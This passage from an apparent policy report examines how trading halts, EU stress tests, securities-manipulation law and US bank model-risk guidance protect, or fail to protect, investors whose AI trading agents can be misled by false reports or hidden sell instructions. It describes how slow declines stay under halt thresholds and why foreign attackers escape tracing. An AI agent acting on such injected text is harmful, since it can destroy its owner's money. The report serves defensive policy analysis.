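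EU rules on algorithmic trading go further by requiring investment firms to limit the price, value and number of their orders and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Firms must also stress-test their systems every year with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. This tests whether a system can handle a high volume of messages, but not whether a single false message can mislead it. Private investors who connect an agent to a brokerage account do not normally have to run this test.

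### Trading halts

A trading halt works regardless of why prices are falling. Trading in the shares of most large American companies pauses for five minutes if the price reaches a limit 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. The whole market stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent.

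Halting trading gives people time to check the report, and fixed halts prevented the simulated crashes. However, a halt does not restore what investors have already lost. Exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices, but a deceived agent's sale at the market price does not fit that description. When trading resumes, an agent that reads only the same false feed may sell again.

Smaller or slower falls also don't trigger a halt. The false White House report in 2013 moved the S&P 500 by about 1 per cent, well below today's 7 per cent threshold. A share that lost half a per cent every minute would fall 26 per cent in an hour without a pause, because its recent average would fall with it and the price would stay well within 5 per cent of that average. Most cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared halts, so an agent trading Bitcoin would get less protection.

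### Manipulation law

Anyone who plants a false report to move a share price risks prosecution. American securities law prohibits intentionally or recklessly making untrue statements about important facts in connection with trading. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans people from spreading false signals about a security through the media or the internet if they knew, or should have known, that the signals were false. The ban applies even to people who haven't traded, so it could cover the attacker in Wang and Saxena's threat model, who has no brokerage account.

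A post that people can read is a fairly easy case, even if the attacker mainly wanted to mislead machines. A hidden instruction to sell is a harder case because it may make no false claim about the company. Prosecutors could still treat it as part of a scheme to defraud the agent's owner, or use computer misuse laws.

The law punishes the attacker afterwards and may deter others, but it can't stop an order. The man behind the Emulex hoax of 2000 made about $240,000 and went to prison for 44 months. He was in the United States and had traded on the fall in Emulex's share price, which helped investigators find him. American prosecutors took almost three years to announce charges against members of the Syrian Electronic Army over the 2013 tweet. An attacker abroad who wants disorder more than profit has less to fear from prosecution and leaves no suspicious trade for investigators to trace.

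### The dispute over leaving newer AI out

Supporters of the American exclusion argue that the old framework, SR 11-7, did not fit language models. It was written for models that produce numbers and change at known times, whereas a language model may be updated frequently by its supplier and can give different answers to the same question. Even a critic of the new guidance, writing in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that applying the old rules rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said regulators needed "to determine whether our framework is appropriate", according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*. Attacking models improve so quickly that a detailed attack test written into guidance in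 April could have been out of date by November.

The same critic objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents, so the bank has to guess what answer will satisfy them. Calling a document guidance may not settle its legal force, since the article reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that criminals have adopted AI faster than traditional governance can follow, and that banks remain responsible for the risks.

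Not all banks want entirely new rules for AI. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, calls many of the core principles of model risk management "a good starting point" for generative and agentic AI. This is a reasonable middle position, because a model inventory and an independent challenger are useful whatever the technology, even if the old validation methods are not.

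The OCC's November framework partly addresses the objection by letting banks see what examiners may ask about agents, though it doesn't require them to have answers. Putting generative AI back into SR 26-2 would add less protection against malicious inputs than either side suggests, because the guidance is not enforceable and its validation methods were not designed for attackers. A short rule requiring tests of any system that both reads strangers' text and can affect a customer's money would do more, and it could stay current by letting the testers choose the attacks. The cost would fall hardest on small banks that buy their AI, unless their suppliers ran the tests and shared the results.
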